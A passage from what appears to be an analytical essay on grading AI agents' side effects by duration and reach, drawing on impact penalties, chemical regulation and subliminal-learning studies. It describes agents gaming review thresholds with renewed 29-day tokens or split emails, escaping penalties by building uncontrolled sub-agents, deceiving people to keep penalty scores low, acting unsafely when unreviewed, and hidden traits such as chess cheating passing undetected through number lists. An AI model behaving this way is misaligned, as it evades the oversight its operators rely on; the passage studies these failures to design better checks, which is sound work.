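The method met its targets, but the overseers may have contributed little. A company that ignored them and took the thorough patch for a random 9% of problems, and the default for the rest, would also expect a planted hole in 5% of cases. It would solve about 13.5% of the problems, compared with 14.3% with ten overseers, a difference of two or three problems out of 300. The guarantee limits how often things go wrong however poor the overseers are, so meeting the targets isn't evidence that the scores measure impact.

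The results were better in a text adventure where players can win by lying, stealing or hurting people. Without a penalty, an agent made an avoidable ethical violation in 21.5% of steps and earned 54.0 points on average. With a target of 15%, violations fell to 12.7% and the average score rose to 55.5. An agent that always took the least harmful action earned 35.0 points.

λ changes only when somebody notices a loss, so it responds late to effects that take a long time to appear. Overman and Bayati show that if people learn of a loss up to D actions late, the limit after T actions rises by D/T. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day and the company learns about a misused token 30 days later, so that D is 3,000. After 10,000 actions, the limit is still 30 percentage points higher than it would be if the company had learned immediately. The increase would take 300,000 actions, or more than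 eight years, to fall to one point. Overman and Bayati also say that the method suits a steady rate of ordinary failures better than very rare disasters.

The company with the slow report could still use the formula. One overseer might count the systems that the agent's credentials open, and another might count the outsiders who would receive data. The token would score badly on the first count and the email on the second, so a penalty that added the two would flag either action.

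### What survives a game of telephone

Attainable utility and reach may also be closer than the token and the email suggest. One argument for this starts from John Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which children whisper a message along a line. If each of 100 children has a 99% chance of repeating a word correctly, the chance that all of them do is 37%. If each child's chance is 90%, it falls to 0.003%. Only information that each link passes on almost perfectly survives a long enough chain.

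The theorem applies to any chain in which each layer separates the earlier ones from the later ones, as the air around a toaster separates the toaster from a distant thermometer. By the data processing inequality, information about the start can't increase from one layer to the next. It can't fall below zero either, so it has to level off. From then on, each layer must pass on essentially all the information it received about the start. Wentworth shows that this requires some quantity to stay the same from layer to layer. In a sealed box of gas, the molecules' positions soon become useless for prediction, but their number, the energy and the volume remain useful.

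Copying helps an effect survive. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with a small random error in every cut. The errors largely cancel in the average length of the newest pieces, so the typical error of that average approaches that of a single cut. With only one new piece per round, the typical error after 100 rounds would be ten times as large. A price in 40 mailboxes has both advantages, since it is easy to repeat exactly and exists in many copies.

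In AXRP's *15*, an interview from 2022, Daniel Filan asked Wentworth whether this work was connected with AUP. Wentworth thought that the two were "pretty directly related", for the following reasons:

1. In a large world, most things are far from any given place.
2. Most goals are therefore mostly about distant things.
3. An action here can affect distant things only through information that travels far.
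4. Averaging over many goals will therefore pick out that information.

If this is right, an action that changes attainable utility for many goals should also have a wide reach, and the choice between the two measures would matter much less. But it is a short spoken argument, not a theorem, and Wentworth told AXRP that the mathematics didn't yet deal explicitly with agents. The mathematics also has no unit of distance, so it describes what survives in the limit but not whether an effect lasts 30 days or reaches three organisations. What an observer can learn also depends on their direction from the source. In an example of Filan's, a house beams *The Simpsons* one way and its residents' heart rates another.

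The email fits the argument fairly well once the average includes more goals. The table of token and email values included only three goals, all pursued by the agent. Suppose each of the 40 customers also has the goal of paying less for its orders, with an attainable utility of 10, and learning another customer's price raises this to 13. Over all 43 goals, the email changes attainable utility by 121 out of 430, or 0.28. The token, if nobody steals it, changes it by 14 out of 430, or 0.03. The email then has the bigger effect on both measures.

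The token fits the argument for convergence badly. The random string that makes it work is perfectly conserved information, and the company's backups may preserve it for years, but it doesn't spread until somebody uses it. Attainable utility depends on what the agent could do with the token if it tried, whereas reach depends on what will probably happen. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a thief uses the token this year, the total variation distance for an outside observer is at most 0.001, while the agent's own prospects have already improved by nearly half. The argument works for effects that have started to spread, but not for access that nobody has used, which is where a second measure would be most valuable.

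### Whose abilities, and which goals

Naming the customers' goals also raises an objection to AUP as originally defined. The penalty measures what the agent can achieve and ignores what the people affected can achieve. For example, an agent can reveal a customer's confidential price without changing its own ability to achieve goals.

Turner replies that the agent's ability can serve as a proxy for everyone else's. An agent with an open-ended goal does catastrophic damage mainly by gaining power at people's expense, so an agent that has no reason to gain power has little reason to take away theirs. This answer is plausible for catastrophes, but it doesn't cover the email, which harms a customer without making the agent more powerful.

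Measuring people's abilities directly has its own problems. In a comment on Turner's post, Wentworth pointed out that people judge their prospects by what they believe, so an agent that had to keep those judgements high could succeed by deceiving them. Turner agreed and gave a worse case, in which a driver is about to realise that the car is heading for a cliff. The agent distracts the driver because the realisation would lower the driver's estimate of what they can achieve.

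Another commenter, riceissa, objected that an agent would need a detailed understanding of human values to know which abilities matter, and that with that understanding it might not need an impact penalty. Matthew Barnett answered that mistakes in the auxiliary goals should do less damage than mistakes in the main goal, where even a slight error could be catastrophic because the agent pursues that goal as far as it can. A slightly wrong auxiliary goal only makes the penalty a little less accurate.

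The choice of goals still affects the result. If the only auxiliary goal were to keep the report fast, neither the token nor the email would bring a penalty. The experiments suggest that random goals overlap enough to protect boxes and green patterns, physical things that many goals depend on. A few random goals are unlikely to include keeping one customer's price secret from another.

Wentworth himself has a different doubt about AUP. He told AXRP that it would probably more or less stop an AI from wrecking the world, but that such an AI couldn't do much of interest. If asked for a strange new material that takes huge amounts of energy to produce, it would make as little as possible. If people planned to build new industries with the material, the AI would have a reason to stop them, because those industries would be part of its impact.

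### Agents that build other agents

AUP also has a loophole that Stuart Armstrong described in 2020. The penalty depends on what the agent itself can do, including through any agent it controls. If it builds a second agent that it doesn't control, the second agent's abilities don't count. Persuading a person to do the work could have the same effect. According to Naiff and Goel's summary, a penalty on losing abilities still works when an agent can build others, but a penalty on gaining them can fail.

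Turner's answer relies on a different version of AUP, in which the only auxiliary goal is the agent's own task. To keep the penalty at zero, the second agent would have to stop the first from ever becoming better at that task, so the first would have little reason to build the second. But this version drops the random goals that protected the box and the green patterns. A critic objected that it can't prevent side effects even in principle, and that it had been tested only on an off switch. Turner conceded that it hadn't been thoroughly validated.

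Duration and reach have an advantage when an agent passes its access to another agent. Suppose the agent at the company creates the token, gives it to a second agent and deletes its own copy. A later check of the first agent's abilities would find nothing, because it can do no more than before. If the second agent then uses the token to copy customer records, those copies are part of the first agent's footprint, because they wouldn't exist if it had done nothing. An investigator could find them without knowing which agent was in control, if somebody was watching the records.

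## Turning duration and reach into a risk grade

Chemical regulators already grade substances by how long they last and how far they travel. A new substance may do harm in a way nobody has thought of yet, so a list of known harms can't be complete. A manager judging an unused access token faces the same difficulty.

In 1996, the environmental chemist Martin Scheringer proposed two measures, persistence and spatial range, that work without any knowledge of what a chemical does to living things. Scheringer, Bennett and colleagues (1999), in *Relationship Between Persistence and Spatial Range of Environmental Chemicals*, calculate both for a chemical that somebody releases at a steady rate, Q, until losses balance releases and the total amount in the environment settles at M. Then

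persistence = M / Q

If a factory releases 10 kg a day and the total settles at 300 kg, the chemical lasts 30 days on average. The spatial range is the distance that contains the middle 95% of the chemical's distribution. Neither measure depends on an observer or on the amount released. A gram and a thousand tonnes of the same chemical have the same persistence, so a regulator has to consider the quantity separately.

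For a chemical that spreads in both directions as the air mixes, the paper gives

spatial range ≈ 6 × √(D × τ)

where D is the rate of mixing and τ (tau) is the average time a molecule spends in the air. With the paper's value for D, 2 million square metres per second, a chemical that stays in the air for 10 days has a range of about 7,900 km. One that stays for 40 days has twice that range.

Scheringer and colleagues also simulated a set of real chemicals in a model of the Earth made of 80 cells in a ring, each with soil, water and air. The time a chemical spent in the air predicted its range well, but its overall persistence did not, because a chemical can last for years in the soil and seldom get into the air. A regulator therefore needs to know both persistence and range, just as an engineer needs to know both duration and reach for the faulty update and the unread line in an archive.

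### The criteria in a treaty

The Stockholm Convention's *Information Requirements and Screening Criteria* set thresholds for chemicals that a country proposes to restrict worldwide. Other kinds of evidence, such as monitoring data, can also satisfy each criterion.

| Criterion | Main test |
|---|---|
| Persistence | A half-life of more than two months in water, or more than six months in soil or sediment |
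| Long-range transport | Worrying levels far from the source, or a model that predicts transport. A chemical that travels mainly by air should have a half-life there of more than two days |
| Build-up in living things | A concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the water |
| Adverse effects | Evidence of harm, or toxicity data that show the potential for it |

A half-life is the time it takes for half of a substance to break down. With a half-life of six months, a quarter is left after a year.

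According to the *Pesticide Registration Toolkit*, a guide from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a chemical has to meet all four of the treaty's criteria. The FAO's tool for identifying hazardous pesticides checks only persistence and build-up, because the agency considers the criteria for transport and harm partly subjective. So even regulators with decades of practice find reach harder to reduce to a number than duration, and under the treaty, duration and reach together aren't proof of risk.

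### Chlorofluorocarbons and harm discovered late

In *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?* (2019), Cousins, Ng and colleagues argue that the treaty demands too much, and that regulators should be able to act on high persistence alone, without evidence of harm. One of their main examples is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and foams.

Companies had produced CFCs on a large scale since the late 1930s, but nobody found them in the open air until James Lovelock's electron capture detector made tiny traces measurable. Lovelock detected them across the Atlantic in the early 1970s and concluded in 1973 that their presence posed "no conceivable hazard". A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to cut emissions in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later agreed to phase CFCs out. But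 CFCs last from many decades to more than a century in the upper atmosphere, so the ozone layer needs decades to recover.

Lovelock correctly judged how far CFCs had spread but underestimated their risk. A grade based on duration and reach would have flagged them before anyone knew they damaged the ozone layer. *Fate Modelling Within LCA* (2000) uses CFCs as a reason to grade textile chemicals by persistence and spatial range, whether or not they are known to be toxic.

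Cousins and colleagues argue that if people keep releasing a persistent chemical, its concentration keeps rising, and so does the chance of some effect, known or unknown. They add that once somebody discovers the effect, nobody can quickly remove the chemical from the oceans or the air. With a short-lived chemical, a ban ends the exposure soon after the discovery.

They illustrate this with a model in which people release two kinds of chemical into the air at the same rate. One has a half-life of 2 days and the other of 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. The total amount of the short-lived chemical levels off within 20 days. The long-lived one takes between 33 and 48.5 years to level off, depending on how readily it moves into the soil, and its final amount is more than 500 times greater. In a second scenario, releases rise for ten years and then fall for ten. The amount of the short-lived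 chemical rises and falls with them, while the amount of the long-lived one keeps growing for more than four years after releases peak.

### Lasting things that do little harm

Sand, salt and nitrogen gas also persist. Cousins and colleagues exclude these by limiting their proposal to organic chemicals, but some persistent organic chemicals also seem fairly harmless. They mention trifluoroacetic acid, which has low toxicity according to current knowledge. They would flag it anyway, because what was known about CFCs in 1973 was also reassuring.

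Their evidence for this is weaker than their model. They describe three families of persistent chemicals that caused serious damage, and say that many others have too. But researchers study a chemical most closely once it has caused trouble, so we can't use a list of famous cases to estimate what share of persistent chemicals are harmful. Their argument about timing is stronger. When a mistake takes decades to undo, it makes sense to be more careful beforehand, even if most persistent chemicals turn out to be safe.

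Their proposal also includes a step that would help with AI agents. After flagging a persistent chemical, regulators would ask whether each use is essential. They would phase out the non-essential uses first and try to prevent emissions from the rest. In the slow report example, the new code and the token can both last for years. The company needs the code, so it would keep it and watch for problems. It doesn't need the token, so somebody should cancel it, even if nobody can say what harm it might do. This answers the objection that measuring duration counts against a good repair, because duration only determines when to ask whether something is essential.

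### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

A chemical's half-life in a given medium is roughly constant, because each molecule has about the same chance of breaking down today as it had yesterday. An agent's effects don't have a constant half-life. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the relative rate at which developers changed agents' code shifted over the months and varied from one agent to another. Other effects, such as an access token, don't decay at all until they expire.

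A spreadsheet can also be copied a thousand times without degrading, whereas a chemical doesn't increase in quantity and becomes more dilute as it spreads.

Chemists also have standard tests and tools. OECD (2026) describes the latest version of a spreadsheet program that regulators around the world use for screening. The user enters a chemical's half-lives in soil, water and air, along with at least two of three numbers that describe how it divides between air, water and a fatty solvent. The program then plots overall persistence against the distance at which the concentration has dropped to 37% of its initial value. No equivalent program could calculate how many months the effects of an AI action, such as merging code, would stay detectable.

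Chemical regulators, though, mostly depend on estimated half-lives, because measured ones exist for only 2.2% of 14,203 chemicals, according to *Assessing the Persistence and Mobility of Organic Substances to Protect Freshwater Resources*. In *Evaluating environmental persistence*, Webster, Mackay and Wania (1998) warn of severe problems in estimating half-lives. They also show that pass/fail limits can misclassify chemicals, because overall persistence also depends on whether a chemical enters the environment through air, water or soil.

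Companies could still borrow the OECD program's use of reference cases. The program includes data on ten reference compounds, so a user can see where a new chemical falls among familiar ones. A company could pick ten actions whose effects its engineers understand well, such as clearing a cache or emailing a supplier, and ask which of them a new action most resembles.

### Impact levels in law

Some rules for automated decisions already refer to duration. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal departments, has four impact levels. The effects of a Level I decision are usually reversible and brief, and those of a Level II decision are likely to be reversible and short-term. At Level III they are ongoing and difficult to reverse, and at Level IV they are perpetual and irreversible. Departments find the level with a long questionnaire that includes questions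 about how long the effects will last and whether anyone can reverse them. At the top two levels, a person has to make the final decision.

In these descriptions, effects that last longer are also harder to reverse. That fits many decisions about people, such as refusing someone a benefit, but not the token, which may last forever unless someone with the right permission cancels it, which takes seconds. The token therefore matches Level I on reversibility and Level IV on duration.

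The European Union's AI Act refers to reversibility and reach but not directly to duration. Article 7 lets the European Commission add new uses to the Act's list of high-risk AI systems. The Commission must consider, among other criteria, how intense the potential harm is, whether it could affect many people, and how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. Outcomes that damage health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. These criteria apply to whole categories of use, such as sorting job applications, so they don't grade individual actions, such as sending an email.

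The EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the largest risks from the most capable models. It lists features that can contribute to such a risk, including dependence on how widely people use the model, cascading effects, and changes that persist and take extraordinary effort to repair. The Code mentions duration here as part of describing irreversibility. It gives no number of days or people for any of these features.

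Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose a more explicit scale for agents. An agent with minor impact typically causes local and temporary changes, one with intermediate impact causes substantial and enduring ones, and one with comprehensive impact can reshape its whole environment. A table then combines this level with the kind of environment:

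| Impact | Simulated | Acts through people | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Below the first row, each step down or to the right adds one to the grade, as in a sum. The first row is all zeros, as in multiplication by zero, because an agent that can't change anything gets zero wherever it is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the table as initial guidance and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added. They rate what an agent can do, but the company with the slow report needs to rate what its agent is about to do. Their scale also has no level for a local but enduring change, like the token.

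### A weighted sum without duration

To get one grade from several scores, somebody has to choose a formula. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, use a weighted sum. They grade "skills", packages of instructions and code that people share to give agents new abilities. A language model reads each skill and scores it from 0 to 3 on five dimensions:

- IFR (instruction fidelity risk) is how easily text from a user could change what the skill does.
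- DG (data gravity) is how sensitive its data are.
- AI (action irreversibility) is how hard its actions are to undo.
- BR (blast radius) runs from one user's own resources to outside organisations.
- CA (chain amplification) is how much more dangerous the skill becomes in combination with others.

The Skill Agentic Risk Score is then

(2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) / 2.7

which runs from 0 to 10. A score below 4 is low, from 4 it is medium, from 7 high and from 9 critical. The formula has no term for duration.

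In a weighted sum, low scores can offset high ones. Suppose a skill posts a fixed announcement to every newspaper in the country. It uses no sensitive data, nobody can change its text, and it doesn't combine with anything, so it scores 0 on three dimensions. It scores 3 for both irreversibility and blast radius. The total is 10.5 / 2.7 = 3.9, or low risk, even if the announcement is false and starts a panic.

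Hossain and colleagues say they chose the weights by judgement and report that changing them makes little difference. Their example is an average profile of skills that corrupt an agent's memory, which scores 6.65 with their weights and 6.59 with equal ones. But all five scores in that profile are close to 2, so almost any weights would give a similar result. For the announcement, however, equal weights give exactly 4.0, which moves it from low to medium.

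The table applies the formula to the four actions from the slow report. Scoring single actions this way is an illustration, and the scores are based on a rough reading of the published definitions. IFR is 2 for all four actions because the manager's wording influences which tools the agent chooses.

| Action | IFR | DG | AI | BR | CA | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server setting | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.3, low |
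| Merged code | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4.6, medium |
| Emailed spreadsheet | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6.5, medium |
| Unused token | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5.9, medium |

The token ranks surprisingly high, in second place, because of its scores for secret data and for use in a chain of actions. A thief could combine it with almost anything. But a token that expires in an hour would also score 5.9, so the company couldn't improve its grade by setting an expiry date.

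### Adding, multiplying or taking the worst

Suppose the company makes its own scale with three dimensions, each scored from 1 to 4.

| Score | Duration | Reach | Difficulty of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to a day | One system | Someone can restore the exact earlier state |
| 2 | Up to a month | Several systems in the company | Someone can restore most of it |
| 3 | Up to a year | One outside organisation | Only a long or uncertain effort would work |
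| 4 | Longer, or unknown | Several outside organisations | Nobody can undo it |

The company reviews its server settings every six months, so the setting gets 3 for duration. The other three actions get 4.

| Action | Duration | Reach | Undoing | Sum | Product | Worst score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server setting | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Merged code | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
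| Emailed spreadsheet | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | 4 | 4 |
| Unused token | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The email ranks first or ties for first under every rule. The token's rank changes most. It ties with the server setting for last under the sum, ranks last under the product, and ties for first when only the worst dimension counts. Doubling the weight of duration in the sum would put the token ahead of the setting, 10 to 9.

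Multiplying duration by reach makes sense when the product is a meaningful quantity. If a setting slows four programs for 30 days, that is 120 program-days of slowness, the same as two programs for 60 days. Multiplying the scores in the table doesn't give such a quantity, because a duration score of 4 might mean two years or twenty, and a reach score of 4 doesn't mean twice the reach of a 2. Multiplying also gives a very low grade to anything that scores low on one dimension. This can underrate the token, whose reach is low only until somebody steals it.

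A related problem is that the sum depends on the numbers people choose as labels. If the company called its top score 10 instead of 4, to stress how serious it is, the token's sum would rise to 12 while the setting's stayed at 6, even though the definitions behind the scores hadn't changed. Grading by the worst dimension avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

The last column, the lowest score, works like the Stockholm Convention. If an action has to score at least 3 on every dimension before anyone reviews it, only the email qualifies. Cousins and colleagues' proposal is closer to the worst-score rule, since a high enough persistence score is sufficient by itself. With a duration threshold of 3, all four actions qualify, and the outcome then depends mostly on the proposal's second question, whether the lasting thing is necessary.

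Using the worst score seems the best of these rules for deciding what a person should review, provided that few actions get the top score. The token gets a high grade despite its two low scores. The rule is poor at ranking, since three of the four actions tie, so a manager with time for only one review could use the sum to break the tie. Showing the separate scores next to the grade would also help, because a single number hides cases where they disagree. Hossain and colleagues report their score separately from a conventional security score for this reason, and the same argument applies to the five dimensions that their own formula merges.

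### When nobody knows the duration

A grade used to decide whether an agent may act has to be assigned before the action, so it depends on a forecast. Raters using the company's scale only have to choose whether an effect will last for a day, a month or a year, but they often won't be able to choose reliably, since forecasts for agents' code were little better than guesses even with categories about that broad.

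The company then needs a default for unknown durations. If it treats them as short, an agent gets better grades the less anyone knows about its tools. Treating them as long, as the scale above does, is more cautious and gives people a reason to make the duration known. Waghmare and Sufi's rule similarly puts unrecognised tools in the irreversible class. If an engineer sets the token to expire after 30 days, that removes most of the uncertainty without any forecasting and lowers both the token's duration score and its worst score from 4 to 2.

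An agent may use hundreds of tools whose effects nobody has timed, and if the cautious default gives nearly everything a 4, the grade stops being useful. Cousins and colleagues mention that when nobody has tested a chemical, regulators may infer its persistence from tests of similar ones, a method called read-across. A company could similarly assign an untimed tool the duration of the reference action it most resembles, and keep the 4 for tools that resemble no reference action.

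The choice of observer also affects the grade. If the company keeps its logs for seven years, anyone who reads them can detect every action for seven years, and every action scores 4. Armstrong and Levinstein raise a similar problem for their impact penalty. People might report and discuss an action just because an AI had done it, and this might influence research or economic policy, so any useful action might count as high impact. A company can avoid the simplest version of this problem by excluding its own logs from what the observer may look at.

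### Missed risks and needless approvals

Any threshold for asking a manager will let some harmful actions through and stop some harmless ones. Suppose the company's agents take 1,000 actions a week, ten of which would do harm.

| A manager reviews | Reviews per week | Harmful actions reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with a worst score of 4 | 60 | 6 of 10 |
| Actions with a worst score of 3 or 4 | 250 | 9 of 10 |

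Lowering the threshold adds 190 reviews and covers three more harmful actions, or about 63 extra reviews for each. If a review costs $5 of the manager's time and always catches the problem, preventing each extra harm costs about $317. That is well worth paying if the typical harm is a leaked price list, but not if it is a misspelled heading. The calculation probably overstates the benefit of the lower threshold, because a manager with 250 requests a week may start approving them without reading them.

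By the same reasoning, a single action is worth reviewing when the probability of harm multiplied by the loss exceeds the cost of the review. If a review costs $5 and the possible loss is $1,000, the manager should review any action with more than a 0.5% chance of going wrong. Duration and reach give some indication of the size of the loss, but not of the probability of harm.

A company can only make this trade-off if it knows how often its grades are too high and how often they are too low. Hossain and colleagues tested their language-model judge on 78 malicious skills and 22 harmless ones, and report that it caught every malicious skill and flagged no harmless ones. (They also report a precision of 0.96 for the same test, which would mean about three false alarms.) Even with no false alarms among 22 harmless skills, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. At that rate, the company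 would needlessly review nearly 150 of its 990 harmless actions each week.

The choice of judge can matter more than the threshold. Hossain and colleagues tried four language models as judges, and the share of skills flagged ranged from 35% to 95% depending on the model. A company that changes its grading model may therefore have to set its thresholds again.

Shang and colleagues found little sign that agents take more care when nobody will review their work, so the company has little basis for raising the threshold and relying on them to be careful. They took situations where a model had acted safely and rewrote them so that nobody could review the action before it took effect. The model then acted unsafely in 52.3% of these cases. Shang and colleagues also pair each situation where the agent could safely do what the user asked with a similar one where it couldn't, so a model that refuses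 everything does badly. A company could test its grades in the same way, by checking that harmless emails get through and leaks get stopped.

Fixed thresholds also give agents an incentive to stay just below them. If tokens that last more than a month need approval, an agent rewarded for finishing quickly may learn to create 29-day tokens and renew them. Each token gets a 2, though together they give the same access as a token that never expires.

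### Many small effects

A grade describes a single action, but the risk may come from many actions together, as it does with the renewed tokens. If a chemical is released at a steady rate, the amount in the environment is that rate times how long the chemical persists, and the same calculation works for tokens.

Suppose the company's agents leave behind five unneeded tokens each day, and each existing token has a one-in-a-million chance of being stolen each day.

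| | Tokens expire after 30 days | Tokens never expire |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in existence after one year | 150 | 1,825 |
| Average number during the second year | 150 | about 2,740 |
| Chance of at least one theft in the second year | 5% | 63% |

A manager reviewing any one token would find a theft risk of about 0.04% a year and would be right to accept it. That would be true of every token, but there are so many that the company would still probably suffer a theft in the second year. If the company then told its agents to stop creating tokens, the 30-day ones would expire within a month, but the others would remain until somebody found and removed them.

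Reach can accumulate in the same way. One email to 40 customers scores 4 for reach on the company's scale. If an agent emails the 40 customers separately, each email scores 3, and all would fall below a threshold of 4. An agent might do this without trying to avoid the threshold, since writing to customers one at a time is often more polite.

One remedy is to grade running totals as well, such as the number of tokens that exist, the outsiders who have received figures from the orders database this month, and the settings that differ from the standard ones. The company should attach each total to the thing affected, such as the database, because a total for each agent would miss what several agents do together. Armstrong and Levinstein list this as a known issue with low-impact AI, since a series of AIs could have a large impact together even if none did individually. They propose making each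 AI indifferent to the others, but they describe this as a patch for one problem and not a guarantee that there are no more.

Totals also miss effects that only appear in combination. Cousins and colleagues worry about mixtures, in which a persistent chemical that is harmless at its present concentration is still there when people release another one years later. Information can combine in a similar way. For example, an agent might send a customer a list of average prices in March and a list of order volumes in June. Neither list reveals what any other customer pays, but someone with both may be able to work it out. The reviewer grading the June email would have to know what the customer received in March and take it into account.

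## When undetected effects still matter

Running totals and grades for single actions both include only the effects that somebody has found, so an action counts as having no footprint if an observer finds nothing. But an observer can find nothing for several reasons, most of them unrelated to the size of the effect. Counting no footprint looks reasonable for the forgotten Londoner because a person who left no trace at all very probably changed little.

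### Why an observer finds nothing

Suppose an engineer checks the slow report a month after the agent's repair and finds no unwanted effects. There are four possible explanations:

- **The effect has dissolved.** The agent cleared a cache, which has since refilled, and the server now runs as it would have done anyway.
- **The effect exists, but nobody looked.** The new code leaves some refunds out of the report, and the engineer checked only how fast it loads.
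- **The effect exists, but the instruments cannot show it.** A customer has learned another customer's price, and no log records what people know.
- **Someone removed the evidence.** The log that showed who opened a price list is gone, but the people who opened it still know the prices.

We can assume an undetected effect is small only if it has dissolved. In the other three cases, the effect could be any size. The engineer sees only part of the company's state, so by the data processing inequality, the total variation distance the engineer can measure is never greater than the distance in the full state. A large measured distance therefore means that the action made a large difference, but a measured distance near zero is compatible with any true distance up to 1.

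Finding no effect is more reassuring when the check usually finds effects that exist. Suppose half of the agent's merges contain a lasting error. If the check finds 90% of these errors, a merge that passes still has a 9% chance of containing one (0.05/0.55). If it finds only 10%, the chance is 47%, barely below the 50% for an unchecked merge. Without an estimate of this detection rate, a company can't tell how much a pass lowers the chance of an error. It could estimate the rate by planting harmless errors in a test copy and counting how many the check finds.

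### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, one language model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Experiments measured this transfer, even though the available tools could not detect the trait in the data. Companies often train new models on text that older models wrote, so an agent's effects could reach a model that the agent's owner has never heard of.

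The experiment was repeated by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They worked in these steps:

1. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, actor or politician.
2. They had the teacher continue lists of random numbers 30,000 times.
3. They threw out every answer that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
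4. They trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on those lists.
5. They trained a control student in the same way, on lists from a model that had no such instruction.
6. They asked both students neutral questions about their favourites.

With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, the control student named Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for the student with the pro-Trump teacher.

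In a separate check, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Its AUC was 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues had also failed to identify the trait from the data, even with other language models as judges.

Even with an AUC of 0.53 for single lists, a difference could be detectable across many lists. The average score of 10,000 lists would be about ten standard deviations from the average for ordinary lists, if the AUC reflects a real difference and not noise, and the classifier's scores follow bell curves and vary independently. But an observer who noticed this would know only that the lists were unusual, and would have no reason to connect them with pandas.

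### The shared base model

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation of how numbers can pass on a preference assumes that the teacher and the student start with the same weights, the values that determine how a model behaves. Under certain conditions, training the student to imitate the teacher at any task then also makes it more like the teacher in other respects.

Hadley and Gultepe argue that the connection between the trait and the numbers is mostly an accident of those weights. When they added the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. Noise should weaken a connection that any model could learn from, for example if a cat lover favoured the number nine because cats are said to have nine lives.

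Cloud and colleagues found that a love of owls passed between models built from the same base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model (reported in *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026). Later work has weakened this condition without removing it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models and counted how often a student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal.

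| Teacher and student | Trials in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lowest of these shares is well above chance, so a shared base model isn't strictly necessary, but the effect is usually much weaker without one. How far a file of numbers spreads the effect therefore depends on who trains a model on it and which model they use. A tester who tried it on an unrelated model would probably conclude the file was harmless.

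### Tests that miss the trait

Whether a test detects an effect depends as much on the prompt as on the model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. The training examples opened with an instruction that called the student ChatGPT. When the researchers asked about animals with the same instruction, 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. When the instruction called it Qwen instead, only 0.9% did.

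*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher model's favourite animal in stories and other everyday answers. A tester who asked only the one-word question would have missed most of the effect.

Dubiński and colleagues, who include some of the original researchers, passed on a conditional trait. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number lists did so for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and 0.0% of those with men's names, so a tester who tried only men's names would have reported no effect. The team also passed on a tendency to cheat at chess. After training, the student attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%.

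Subliminal learning varies a lot with the training method and the model. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on instead of changing all of a model's weights, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. They called it a fragile artefact of LoRA, which seems too strong because others have produced it with full training. When Feng and colleagues used 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, 3% of answers named cats after full training, compared with 87% with the smallest add-on. But full training also transferred the preference when they used far more data, and Tang and colleagues produced the effect with full training in a small model. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no subliminal learning in the model Ministral. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports it in models that process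 images as well as text.

A better method can also detect an effect that other methods miss. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, September 2026) presents a method for finding the instruction that would have made a model most likely to write the data. It first adjusts a block of numbers that stands in for the instruction, then asks the model to put the block into words and keeps the wording that best fits the data. The recovered instruction named the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 runs. An older method of the same kind did so in 17, and seven other search methods did so in none.

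The method recovered the trait even from data that had not changed the student. Analysts could not find the trait in the same kind of file in 2025, but a year later this method could. A company that grades an agent's output as having no detectable effect should keep a sample of it, because the grade may need to change when someone develops a better detection method.

### Opposite signs for the same word

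In a footprint measure, an effect that is harder to detect gets a better score. Engineers who study how machines and processes fail do the reverse. Their method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), dates from the US military of the 1940s, and people now use it in factories, hospitals and many other places. They list the ways something could go wrong and rate each from 1 to 10 for severity (S), how often it occurs (O), and how hard it is to detect (D). Then

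risk priority number = S × O × D

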